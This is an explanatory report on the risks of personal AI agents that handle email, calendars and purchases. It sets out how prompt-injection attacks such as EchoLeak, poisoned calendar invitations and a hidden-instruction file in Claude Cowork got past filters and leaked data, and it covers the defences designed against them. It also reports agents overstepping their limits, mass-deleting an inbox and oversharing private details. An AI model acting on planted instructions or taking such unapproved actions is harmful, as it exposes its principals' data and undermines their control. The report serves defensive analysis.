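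Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They have stopped checking each step and watch for problems instead. This suits a programmer who has the agent's output on the screen, but not Nora, who delegated the dentist appointment because she was going into a meeting and couldn't watch the agent.

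### How small error rates add up

A short calculation shows why a fairly good agent with a fairly good check can still be likely to cause trouble. Let *p* be the chance that any one action is wrong, *m* the chance that the check misses an action that is wrong, and *n* the number of actions. An action is then both wrong and missed with probability *pm*. It causes no trouble with probability 1 − *pm*, and all *n* actions cause no trouble with probability (1 − *pm*)^*n*. The chance that at least one wrong action gets through is therefore

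1 − (1 − *pm*)^*n*.

Suppose that one action in 200 is wrong (*p* = 0.5%) and that the check misses half of those (*m* = 50%). Each action then has a 0.25% chance of being wrong and getting past the check. Over 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one such error is about 92%, and the expected number is 2.5. Nora's dental errand took seven actions, counting the searches. At two such errands a day, her agent would reach 1,000 actions in about ten weeks.

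The next table keeps *p* at 0.5% and changes the check. The first row shows a person who approves everything by reflex. The third uses the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for its auto mode on a coding agent. The rate for errands could be quite different.

| Share of wrong actions the check misses | Chance of at least one error in 100 actions | Chance of at least one error in 1,000 actions |
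|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39% | 99% |
| 50% | 22% | 92% |
| 17% | 8% | 57% |
| 5% | 2% | 22% |

The value of *p* is only an illustration. Nobody knows the true figure for Muse or dots, and it must vary a lot between tasks such as searching a calendar and haggling with a stranger.

The formula also assumes that the actions are independent, so that one error makes the next neither more nor less likely, and that *p* and *m* stay the same. The first assumption failed badly in Yue's inbox, where one lost instruction led to more than 200 wrong deletions in a row. When errors cluster like this, the same average error rate means fewer days with errors but much worse ones when they happen, so 92% would overstate the chance of any error while making the likely damage seem smaller than it is. Approval fatigue breaks the second assumption, because *m* rises as requests pile up, and a person who catches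 half the errors in the first week may catch very few by the tenth.

The formula also weights all errors equally, so a search of the wrong week counts as much as a home address sent to a stranger. With *n* in the thousands, preventing every error is hopeless, and it makes more sense to concentrate on the few that would do serious damage.

### Ways to make errors cheaper

An agent can make better use of a person's limited attention by asking only before actions that can't be undone. Nora would then see perhaps one request a day and might read it. But these actions can be hard to recognise. Permanently deleting a file is easy to identify because it requires a particular command. Messages are harder because the agent uses the same tool to send all of them. A second email can withdraw a request to the practice for a free morning, but an email containing Nora's address can't be taken back. Telling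 them apart usually requires another model to read and judge each message, and that model will miss some too. Even so, checking for a few specific things, such as a home address, an agreed price or a promise to be somewhere, would have caught most of what went wrong for Robb.

The agent could also delay its messages. It writes the email, tells Nora, and sends it an hour later unless she cancels it. She doesn't have to do anything when the message is fine. But silence then counts as approval, even if she is asleep or in a meeting. An hour's delay wouldn't matter to the dental practice, but a Marketplace buyer might have bought another keyboard by then. There seem to be no published measurements of how many errors people catch during such a delay, so the case for it rests on common sense.

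For the principal's own data, being able to undo an action is better than either, because it works even if nobody is paying attention at the time. Anthropic's Claude Cowork can open a folder in a mode that lets it read and write files but not delete them. Google's `gmail.modify` scope similarly lets an agent move messages to the bin, where they normally stay for 30 days, but not erase them immediately. The comments in Yue's screenshot use the word "trash", and if the commands only moved her mail to Gmail's bin, she could have restored it. However, effects outside the principal's accounts often can't be undone. Muse could apologise to Usman, but he had still lost his evening and learned where Robb lives.

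Limits on money, time and quantity restrict the damage an error can do, though they don't make errors less likely. A spending limit is the easiest to enforce, because a simple program can compare the amount of a payment with the limit. A minimum price for the keyboard would have been harder to enforce, since the price was in the text of a chat. Time limits help because people forget standing permissions. Robb wanted help for a day, but "Allow Always" has no end date. Axios noted that Sentinel can limit a permission to a period, so "allow until tonight" would have been possible in principle. Limits on quantity deserve more attention than they get. If OpenClaw had paused for approval after every 20 deletions, Yue would have lost 20 emails before the first pause, and she would have realized something was wrong when it asked to delete another 20.

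Logs mostly show an error after it has happened. Meta promises Muse's users a complete record of what the agent has done and what it plans to do. The record of plans is more useful, provided somebody reads it before the agent acts. Anthropic points out that once a hijacked agent has sent data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised action. Similarly, in an ordinary misunderstanding such as Robb's, a list of sent messages would not show which ones he had meant to allow. To settle his disagreement with Meta, the log would need to contain the exact wording of the approval request, his answer, the time he gave it, and the permission the agent relied on to send each later message.

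## Instructions hidden in emails, invitations and web pages

Robb's and Yue's agents went wrong without an attacker, while working from their principals' own instructions. An outsider can also make an agent misbehave by planting text that the agent reads and follows as if it came from its principal, which is called prompt injection. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) notes that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for language models.

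### One stream of text

Most software keeps commands separate from data. If a patient registers at Nora's dental practice under a name that is also a database command, a well-built booking system stores the name without running it. A language model has no such separation. The program around the model combines the provider's instructions, Nora's request and the text of any emails it found into one sequence, and the model generates its output from the whole sequence.

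The program marks where each part begins, and providers train their models to give the principal's request more weight than text that a tool returns. But this training produces only a tendency, which a well-written email can sometimes overcome. In Microsoft's example, an attacker adds an instruction to the end of a software bug report. A person would see the instruction as an odd footer, but the model receives "one continuous string of text".

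Telling the model to ignore every instruction in an email wouldn't work either, because many errands consist of doing what someone asks in an email. If the receptionist wants Nora's date of birth to confirm the appointment, a useful agent should probably reply with it. The agent has to judge who is asking and whether Nora would agree, but an attacker can write an email that looks just like the receptionist's.

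An attacker can easily get text in front of the agent. Anyone who knows Nora's address can email her, and many calendars show an invitation before its recipient has accepted it. Attackers can also put text in web pages, product reviews and shared documents. They can hide it from people, for example by writing it in white on a white background, but this may be unnecessary when an agent handles the mail, because a person may never look at it.

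Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives designers the rule of thumb that an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent do anything it can do at its user's request. The scopes Nora granted her agent therefore also limit what an attacker can make it do.

### Three conditions for stealing data

An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send data out. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An email agent meets all three conditions by design, as Nora's errand shows.

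| Condition | How the dental errand meets it | What Nora would lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent can search her whole mailbox | It couldn't find the practice's confirmation |
| Text from outsiders | It reads the receptionist's reply, and anyone else's email that the search finds | It couldn't learn which times the practice offers |
| A way to send data out | It emails the practice | She would have to send each message herself |

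Even if Nora never lets the agent send a message, she has not removed the third condition, which looks like the easiest to give up. An agent that reads mail can still leak data through an unrestricted browser. To open a web page, a browser sends the page's address to the site's server, and an address can contain almost any text. A planted instruction could tell the agent to open a page on the attacker's site with one of Nora's login codes at the end of the address. Loading an image can leak data in the same way.

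Keeping the conditions apart is more practical. An agent that compares restaurant reviews doesn't need access to her mailbox, and without that access a malicious review can't make it leak her emails. The conditions are harder to separate in the dental errand, because the private data and the outsiders' text are in the same inbox.

Other kinds of harm need even less. An attacker who wants to delete Nora's appointments or have her agent buy something only needs the agent to read the planted text and have the power to act. (Who bears the loss from a hijacked payment is a legal question, which a later section takes up.)

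### Attacks through mail, a calendar and a file

The best-known case in a mail assistant is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security published in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail and documents. The attacker sent an employee an email containing planted instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot's search put that email into the model's input alongside confidential material. The model then put some of that material in the address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

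EchoLeak could reach whatever Copilot could draw on for that employee, including email, stored files and Teams chats. Microsoft rated it critical, at 9.3 out of 10, fixed it on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. Copilot already had a filter for planted instructions and another that removed links to outside sites. Aim Security got past the first by wording the email as if it were written for a person, and past the second with a less common way of writing a link. It then sent the data through a Microsoft address that the browser's rules allowed.

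Instructions hidden in a calendar invitation can make an assistant take actions as well as leak data. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair planted text in invitations to users of Google's assistant, Gemini. When a user asked Gemini about the week's events, the invitation became part of the model's input. The 14 attack scenarios they demonstrated included deleting calendar events, taking information from emails, finding out where a user was, starting a video call, and opening the windows and switching on the boiler in a connected home. Some of the planted instructions told Gemini to wait until the user typed something ordinary, such as "thanks", before acting, so that the action seemed to follow from the user's own message.

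The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical. This figure doesn't measure how often an attack would work. They reported their findings to Google, which added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of planted text. The researchers then judged the remaining risk to be very low to medium.

Anthropic describes a case in which a file in a folder that a user had shared with Claude Cowork contained hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. Cowork blocked traffic to unapproved addresses, but it needed access to Anthropic's own service to function, so the upload went through. Anthropic fixed this by making the system reject any key except the one issued for that session.

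Cowork and Copilot each leaked data through an address that its maker had approved. A list of approved addresses limits where data can go, but anyone, including an attacker, can have an account at a large approved service.

Outside researchers found all three weaknesses and reported them to the companies. The cases prove that such attacks work on real products, but they can't show how often criminals use them. The lack of reported thefts isn't very reassuring either, because a hijacked agent's emails look like any others from the principal's account.

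An attack can also outlast the message that carried it. Anthropic warns that text planted in an agent's memory is loaded again every time the agent starts. If Nora's agent copied an attacker's instruction into its notes, it could still follow that instruction the next day, even if she had deleted the email.

### Muse before and after its launch

The day after Muse launched, Mathrubhumi reported that earlier tests had found it vulnerable to prompt injection. In some tests, agents reportedly accessed private photo libraries and sensitive records while processing untrusted material. The account is second-hand, as the newspaper credits analyses by DeepStation, and Meta does not appear to have published the tests.

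Meta's own engineering post comes closest to first-hand confirmation. Sheasha writes that any such agent "will sometimes be attacked via the data it reads". He adds that Meta hardened Muse against problems found by security researchers in a private bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. These findings make the newspaper's claim plausible, but he doesn't say whether they involved the photo libraries, so it remains unconfirmed. Meta now offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, which suggests it doesn't consider the problem solved.

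The most serious public demonstration against Muse started from a different kind of flaw. On 20 November 2026 the security company NebuSec showed that a single malicious web page could take over the agent. *Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a chain of three flaws, starting in the copy of the Chromium browser that Muse uses to turn web pages into PDFs. In NebuSec's lab, the user's conversations and stored memories went to an outside server without any approval request, and the researchers could alter both. They eventually got into the store that holds the user's login details, which Meta had deliberately kept out of the agent's reach. According to NebuSec, the attack affected no real users and Meta had closed the flaws before publication. Meta had not publicly confirmed this when Cornelißen wrote two days later, and *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (The Hacker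 News, 2026) also attributes the news of the fix to NebuSec.

A web page that exploits a browser bug and one that contains a planted instruction would look the same to Nora, but they need different remedies. A software update can completely fix the browser bug, whereas training a model to distrust web pages does not fix it at all. The flaws that Koebler reported Meta had found in virtual-machine software before launch were also ordinary software faults. Meta offers its top bounty of $300,000 for an escape from the virtual machine, since one escape could expose other users and Meta's own systems. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) reports another flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, but such access alone is not evidence of prompt injection.

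### Training, filters and repeated attempts

Providers' first defence is to train the model on examples in which a document contains a planted instruction and the correct response is to continue with the user's task. Meta says it trained Muse's model with prompt injection in mind. Providers also run filters, usually smaller models, that look for planted instructions before the text reaches the main model. Anthropic applies such checks to both web pages and the output of connected tools, because a trustworthy connector can still deliver a malicious document.

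These defences have become quite good. Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, one of its 2026 models, in the security company Gray Swan's prompt injection test. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt each one to what had failed before, they succeeded between 5% and 6% of the time.

An attacker's overall chance of success depends as much on the number of attempts as on the success rate of each one. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance, at least one of 100 succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.1% each, the probability for 100 attempts falls to about 9.5%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. An attacker can therefore offset a tenfold improvement in the model's resistance by sending ten times as many emails, unless the provider or the mail service notices the volume and blocks them.

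Gray Swan's result of 5% to 6% is lower than the 9.5% expected from independent attempts, even though its attackers could learn from their failures. Rounding may explain part of the difference, since a single-attempt rate of 0.06% would give almost 6%. The attempts may also not be independent. If a few scenarios are easy to attack and the rest nearly impossible, repeating an attack on a hard one helps very little. Even with an average this low, a particular kind of email could work against Nora's agent nearly every time.

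An attacker can find that kind of email without repeatedly writing to Nora. They can subscribe to the same agent, connect it to their own mailbox and experiment until something works. Nora might then receive a single message, refined over hundreds of attempts. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many people. If a million people's agents each read one planted email, a success rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 hijacked agents.

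These figures describe a model under test, and a finished product would add its own filters and limits. They also cover only text that arrives from outside. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious request that looked like routine set-up instructions but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, nothing marked it as foreign to the model. Nora could fall for the same trick if somebody sent her a seemingly useful paragraph to paste into her agent.

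### Labels and rules about where data may go

Information-flow control uses rules to prevent certain outcomes even when the model follows planted text. Each piece of data has one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything the agent produces inherits the strictest labels of the data used to produce it. Before each action, a separate program checks the labels against a fixed policy and allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

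In May 2026, Microsoft added an experimental version of its system of this kind, FIDES, to its toolkit for building agents. Suppose Nora's agent uses these rules, and a stranger emails her and mentions her dental practice. The email contains a planted instruction for the agent to find a login code and send it to the stranger.

1. The agent searches Nora's mail for the practice, and the stranger's email comes up. The system labels it untrusted, with {Nora, stranger} as its permitted readers.
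2. The model follows the planted text and searches for a login code. The system allows this, because a search of her own mailbox reveals nothing to anyone else. The code is in an email from a shop, with {Nora, shop} as its permitted readers.
3. The model has now read both emails, so anything it writes may contain material from either. Only people who could read both may read the result: {Nora, stranger} ∩ {Nora, shop} = {Nora}. The result is also untrusted, because one of its sources was.
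4. The model requests an email to the stranger. The stranger isn't among the permitted readers, so the system blocks the email or asks Nora about it. An approval request can tell her where the data came from and who would receive it.

The attack worked completely on the model, but the code still didn't leak. Better wording wouldn't have helped the stranger, because the program that checks labels doesn't interpret the email's text.

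But the same rules make Nora's real errand harder. To write to the practice, her agent reads her calendar, which only she may see, and an old email from the practice, which counts as untrusted because it came from outside. Microsoft's sample policy for a workplace chat lets an agent send a message without asking if everything that influenced the message is trusted or if all its recipients may already read the content. If that policy were applied to email, the agent would have to ask Nora before sending either of its two messages to the practice. She would get as many requests as if she had told it to ask before every email, and might approve them by reflex, the problem described in the previous section.

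Developers can reduce the number of these requests by keeping untrusted text away from the main model. By default, FIDES stores such text separately and gives the main model only a reference to it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and answers questions about it. If the system restricts the answer to a date and a time, the second model can still pass on the receptionist's "Wednesday at half past eight", but there is almost no room for a planted instruction. However, the main model then works from extracts and could miss, say, the receptionist's remark that the practice has moved.

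CaMeL, a design by researchers mostly at Google, also uses two models. The first receives only the principal's request and writes a plan for the whole errand as a short program. The second reads the emails and fills in the values the plan needs, such as the appointment time. Text in an email can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the plan. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before using a tool.

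Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated errands in email, banking, travel and workplace chat. Measuring how much CaMeL reduces performance also requires the agent's score without it. The revised version of the original CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), reports that the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without any defence, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise have done. That loss seems acceptable for an agent with access to someone's whole mailbox, though the result comes from 2025 models and simulated errands.

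Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, say the second model roughly doubles the number of model calls, and estimate that checking ten emails could add more than ten seconds. That delay would matter less to Nora, who was in a meeting, than to someone waiting at a screen. They also note that CaMeL trusts the user's own request, so it wouldn't have detected the malicious request in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

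FIDES relies on developers to label each source of data, and if they forget one, the system treats its contents as trusted and public. This is manageable for a business assistant with a handful of tools, but it is a bigger problem for personal agents. OpenAI's dots can connect to thousands of apps, and one unlabelled app might be enough to let planted text through. Microsoft is considering treating unlabelled sources as untrusted instead, which would be safer but would block more legitimate actions.

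Labels can't establish whether an email is true, either. If someone impersonates the receptionist and offers Wednesday at another address, the agent could put the wrong address in Nora's calendar without breaking any rule about where her data may go.

The rules help even when there is no attack. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't entitled to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Only Alex may read a reply based on both emails, so the system won't let the agent send it to Marco on its own. Marco's email contained no hidden instructions, but without that check he might have got the figures just by asking.

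## What the agent gives away in correspondence and bargaining

Marco's email about the sales figures was an ordinary question from a colleague. A personal agent can harm its principal just by answering such messages too fully or accepting a price too soon. Nobody has attacked the agent in these cases, so a filter that looks for planted instructions will find none.

### An accurate reply that gives too much away

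Suppose Nora's Wednesday appointment is at a fertility clinic instead of the dentist's. Her manager writes to ask whether she can meet at half past eight that morning. The agent looks at her calendar and replies that she can't, because she will be at the fertility clinic. The reply is true, but it gives her manager good reason to think she is trying to have a child.

Marking the appointment as secret wouldn't solve this, because the agent may need to mention it to her partner or the clinic. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity as a way to tell such cases apart. People share information in a particular setting, such as a family or a doctor's surgery, and each setting has norms about who may learn what. On her account, passing information on respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting it came from.

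Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, use her theory to divide any such flow of information into five parts. For the reply to Nora's manager, they would be:

- the kind of information: a medical appointment
- the person it is about: Nora
- the sender: Nora, through her agent
- the recipient: her manager
- the way it travels and on what condition: an email explaining a refusal, which Nora hasn't seen

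Changing one part can change whether sharing the information is acceptable. The same sentence would be fine in a message to Nora's partner, or to her manager if she had already asked for the morning off for treatment. Shao and colleagues give the example of John, whose agent learns from his calendar that he is talking to other companies about a job and mentions it in an email to his manager. Repeating this would be acceptable if the agent had learned it from the transcript of a meeting the manager attended.

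The agent could have answered the question by saying that Nora was busy at half past eight but free from eleven. An agent with only Google's free/busy scope couldn't have revealed more, but Nora had given hers broader access so that it could move appointments.

### How often agents leak

To measure how often this happens, researchers invent a person, fill a mailbox, calendar or chat history with details about them, and give an agent an everyday task. Only some of the details belong in the agent's message. Another model checks the message for any that don't belong, and people check a sample of that model's verdicts or the material it works from.

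Shao and colleagues built 493 such cases. Even when told to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked information in 26% of them and Llama-3-70B in 39%. Both models are long out of date, but the study shaped later work by showing that GPT-4 usually judged correctly whether sharing the information was acceptable when asked directly, yet could still leak it when writing an email.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) came to the same conclusion after giving agents 246 tasks on working copies of Reddit, an online shop and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The agents leaked private information in roughly 10% to 46% of tasks. However, the table comparing the models' answers about privacy with their actions seems to list task-completion scores where the privacy scores should be. With the privacy scores from the main results, GPT-4o still does worse in action, scoring 92% when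 asked but avoiding leaks in only 64% of tasks. The two Llama models did somewhat better in action than when asked. A model's answers about privacy are therefore a poor guide to what it will do, and they can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

Models leaked more when they wrote longer messages. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. This suggests that Nora's two-sentence email to the dental practice was fairly safe and that a chatty reply to an old friend would be riskier.

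The 2026 tests use much newer models and mostly report higher figures. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague the office-supply entries from a shopping list that also included personal items. The agents leaked in 68% of cases on average. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail and WhatsApp. The best agent leaked in 32.5% of tasks and the worst in 94.4%. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues) found violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9% in simulated office work.

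Goel and Gurevych used a search program that favoured requests on which trial models both finished the task and leaked information. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, and worded them to encourage agents to include more, for instance by asking for a message that would make sense on its own. Because both studies selected for leaks, Nora's agent won't necessarily leak in two emails out of three, and the rise since 2024 doesn't show that models have become more likely to leak.

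Some of the verdicts are also debatable. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and send someone "a quick message with the remaining". It sent all 12 items, and the test counted those about the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner as leaks. A tactful human assistant would probably have left them out, but the user could easily have meant the whole list.

The comparisons between agents are more useful. In Goel and Gurevych's test, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98%, although Gemini was better at including what the task required. All the agents Guo and colleagues tested completed more than 93% of their tasks, so a user who judged them only by task completion would have seen almost no difference. The leak rate also depends on the program that runs the model. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and in 43.6% in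 OpenClaw.

Agents are most likely to leak information that people don't think of as secret. Guo and colleagues found average leak rates of 85% for personal preferences and 76.5% for booking details, compared with 17% for credit card information. The calendar was the leakiest application. The agents were also relatively careful with medical conditions, but Nora's clinic visit is both a medical fact and a calendar booking, and it is hard to predict which way an agent would treat it.

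### Many errands and a long memory

A personal agent writes many messages for the same person, and each one is another chance to reveal private information. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten invented people, each with about 147 facts in the model's memory. They measured the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in a task where it shouldn't have. For GPT-5 this was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. When they ran every task five times, it reached 25.1%, because the model revealed different facts in response to the same request.

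Repetition mattered less in Guo and colleagues' test. The share of tasks in which Claude Opus 5 leaked at least once in Claude Code rose from 32.5% after one run to 46% after five. If every run of every task had carried the same independent risk of 32.5%, the share after five runs would have been about 86% (1 − 0.675^5). Some tasks must therefore cause a leak nearly every time and others hardly ever, so Nora's risk depends heavily on which errands she delegates.

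Mireshghallah and colleagues found that telling models to be discreet made them share either everything or nothing. Goel and Gurevych had much better results with a more specific instruction to name the recipient and the norms that apply to that person before writing. Across three models, leaks fell from 52% to 16% of attempted tasks, and the agents included the necessary information more often. The difference between the two studies' results may come from the wording or from a newer generation of models. Either way, the precaution takes little effort, and a provider could build it in.

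Checking the finished message worked less well. When Goel and Gurevych had a separate model remove private details from each draft, leaks fell from 38% to 10%, but the share of messages containing all the necessary information fell from 63% to 23%. The separate model had no information about the task, so it cut too much. The agent could instead ask its principal for approval, which *PrivacyFlow* (2026) found improves privacy. But frequent requests defeat the purpose of delegating, and people may approve them by reflex.

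Providers can also make the problem worse by accident. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), extra training to make a model more helpful can lead it to bring up remembered details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Friends, family and colleagues

Some of what an agent remembers is about other people. Suppose Nora's sister emails her to say she is getting divorced, which she hasn't told their mother. A month later Nora asks her agent to arrange their mother's birthday dinner, and it writes to their mother that Nora's sister will be coming alone because of the divorce. Only Nora had agreed to let the agent read the sisters' emails.

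The cause may be how the agent stores what it reads. *PrivacyBench* (2025) criticises assistants that treat private chats, work email and purchases as one flat store of knowledge. A note such as "Nora's sister is getting divorced" doesn't record that the news was shared in confidence, which the agent would need to know to handle it properly. Keeping the source with each note would help, as would making notes about other people only when an errand requires them.

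Muse reportedly read the private messages of Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* recounts that he was discussing new iPhones with his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles, when Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column. It also flagged a message from his editor about a deadline. Aten says he had chosen not to give Muse access to his messages. Even if he was mistaken about the setting, Robles and the editor had no setting that would stop Muse from reading what they sent him.

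An agent can also work out things about people who never wrote to its principal. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026) reports that after Emma Roth of The Verge connected her Gmail and Amazon accounts to Muse, it used the shipping address on an order to identify the state where she was visiting her family. That address can also reveal where her relatives live. This wasn't a leak, because Muse told only Roth, who already knew the state.

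Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that 3.9 billion users of Meta's services could feed Muse's memory of friends, family and contacts, with no way to opt out. That figure is the size of Meta's audience, and Muse must have notes on far fewer people, since only a few million use it. The point about opting out is stronger, because Nora can inspect her agent's memory and delete things from it, but her sister can't see it and may not know it exists. Even for users, *FORGETMENOT* (2026) finds that companies' rules on keeping and deleting memories are ambiguous, and that a memory no longer in the user's account may remain on the company's servers.

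When colleagues share one agent, information could also leak from one to another through the agent's memory or internal messages, without anyone sending an email. *PiSAs* (2026) tests whether this happens.

People have always shown their friends' letters to spouses and secretaries, and Nora's sister presumably accepted that risk when she sent her email. But she is less likely to have expected that software would summarise it, keep the summary indefinitely and draw on it when writing to her mother.

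### What the agent loses by revealing a limit

Bargaining is a kind of correspondence in which one careless sentence has a price. Suppose Nora wants a used bicycle and would pay at most $100, while the seller would take as little as $60. Any price in between leaves both better off, and they are haggling over how to divide the $40. The buyer's share of the gain is

(buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's minimum).

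At a price of $90, Nora gets (100 − 90) / (100 − 60), or 25%, of the gain, and the seller gets the other 75%. At $80, they split it equally.

The seller doesn't normally know Nora's limit, so asking for $99 would be risky because she might refuse to pay more than $85. If her agent mentions that she can go up to $100, the seller can hold out for $99 without that risk, which leaves Nora with 2.5% of the gain.

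In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. They told the buyer's agent not to reveal its budget unless necessary, but many agents revealed it as soon as the seller asked. The seller's agent then raised its asking price towards that figure, sometimes above the listed retail price, and the buyer's agent accepted.

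These agents had mistaken a budget for a limit. If a shop sells the same bicycle for $80, Nora's real limit is $80, however much money she has. Paying $90 would give her a share of (80 − 90) / (80 − 60), or −50%, so she would have done better to go to the shop. Even agents that did not reveal a generous budget tended to accept the first price within it. The average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the most and least generous budgets.

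The models in that study are old, and some were weak even in 2025. The stronger ones rarely exceeded their budgets, and several never paid more than the retail price. But newer models can make the opposite mistake, pushing too hard for a good price. In one conversation from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), two agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 bargained over an item that had cost the seller $35 and was worth $41.40 to the buyer. Both agents knew that some price would benefit both sides. The seller's agent asked for $70, and the buyer's agent offered $32, less than the seller's cost. The experiment's safeguard blocked the trade, and neither side gained anything.

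Nora could tell her agent that her limit is $80 when it is really $100. It would then bargain harder and could reveal only the lower figure. But she would lose the bicycle if the seller wouldn't go below $85.

### Whether the stronger agent wins

Companies already use agents to bargain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart uses them for smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, has one that haggles for individual sellers. If two people bargain through agents of unequal ability, the person with the weaker agent may get a worse deal.

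Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same products. When a weak model bought from a strong one, the buyer paid 1% to 2% more than when both were strong. When a weak model sold to a strong one, the seller received 7% to 14% less. The average price was about $1.4 million because the products included real estate, so the percentages probably reflect bargaining over houses more than over small purchases such as headphones.

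Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the same question with real people and small purchases. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 to spend and told Claude, in an interview of under ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded in a marketplace on Slack, the company's chat system, without consulting them again. In the version where employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and one employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

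Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, it randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large because half the items sold for $12 or less. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

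Each extra dollar a seller gets for an item comes from the buyer, so these gains came at the other person's expense. Opus also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku, and those extra deals may have left both sides better off.

The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. Participants rated deals by Opus and Haiku as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the middle. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred Haiku's results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that favourable to Opus about one time in six. People were comparing bundles of different things, in which a difference of a few dollars is easy to miss. Outside an experiment, they wouldn't have had a second bundle to compare.

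Instructions on how to bargain didn't make up for a weaker model. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard and others told them to be nice to colleagues, but Anthropic found that these instructions had no significant effect on prices after controlling for sellers' intended asking prices.

This was a friendly market among volunteers who work for an AI company, and Anthropic, which charges more for Opus than for Haiku, has an interest in showing that the better model is worth the price. But the results agree with those of Zhu and colleagues, who tested other companies' models. The claim that stronger agents get better prices is therefore fairly well supported, at least for the models of 2025. There is less evidence that people with weaker agents don't notice they are losing out, since that finding comes from a single survey.

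An agent can also do badly by choosing the wrong seller before any bargaining starts. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors and the businesses' agents answered them. A customer gained only if the purchase met every requirement, and gained more if the price was lower. The best agents came close to the ideal result when the researchers gave them the three most suitable businesses. When the agents had to search for themselves, going from three search results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

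One reason was that every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. If that is still true of current agents, a business can win sales by replying within a second, and its rivals gain little from being cheaper. A principal could guard against this by telling the agent to collect, say, three offers before accepting any, a rule that an ordinary program could enforce.

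### What the provider stands to gain

In the cases so far, the agent tried to get its principal a good deal, even when it failed. But its provider also has to make money. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that Muse's free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users and that subscriptions help cover computing costs. Muse carries no advertising, he said, but Meta is exploring commerce opportunities that could bring in more revenue.

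If "commerce" came to mean a 5% commission from the seller, Meta would earn $4.50 on Nora's bicycle at $90 and $3.50 at $70. The higher price would cost Nora $20 more but bring Meta only $1 more, so the commission would give Meta little reason to let her overpay. It would give Meta a much stronger reason to make sure she buys something, because Meta would earn nothing if the agent advised her to keep her old bicycle. If only some shops paid the commission, Meta would also gain whenever the agent chose one of them over a cheaper shop that didn't.

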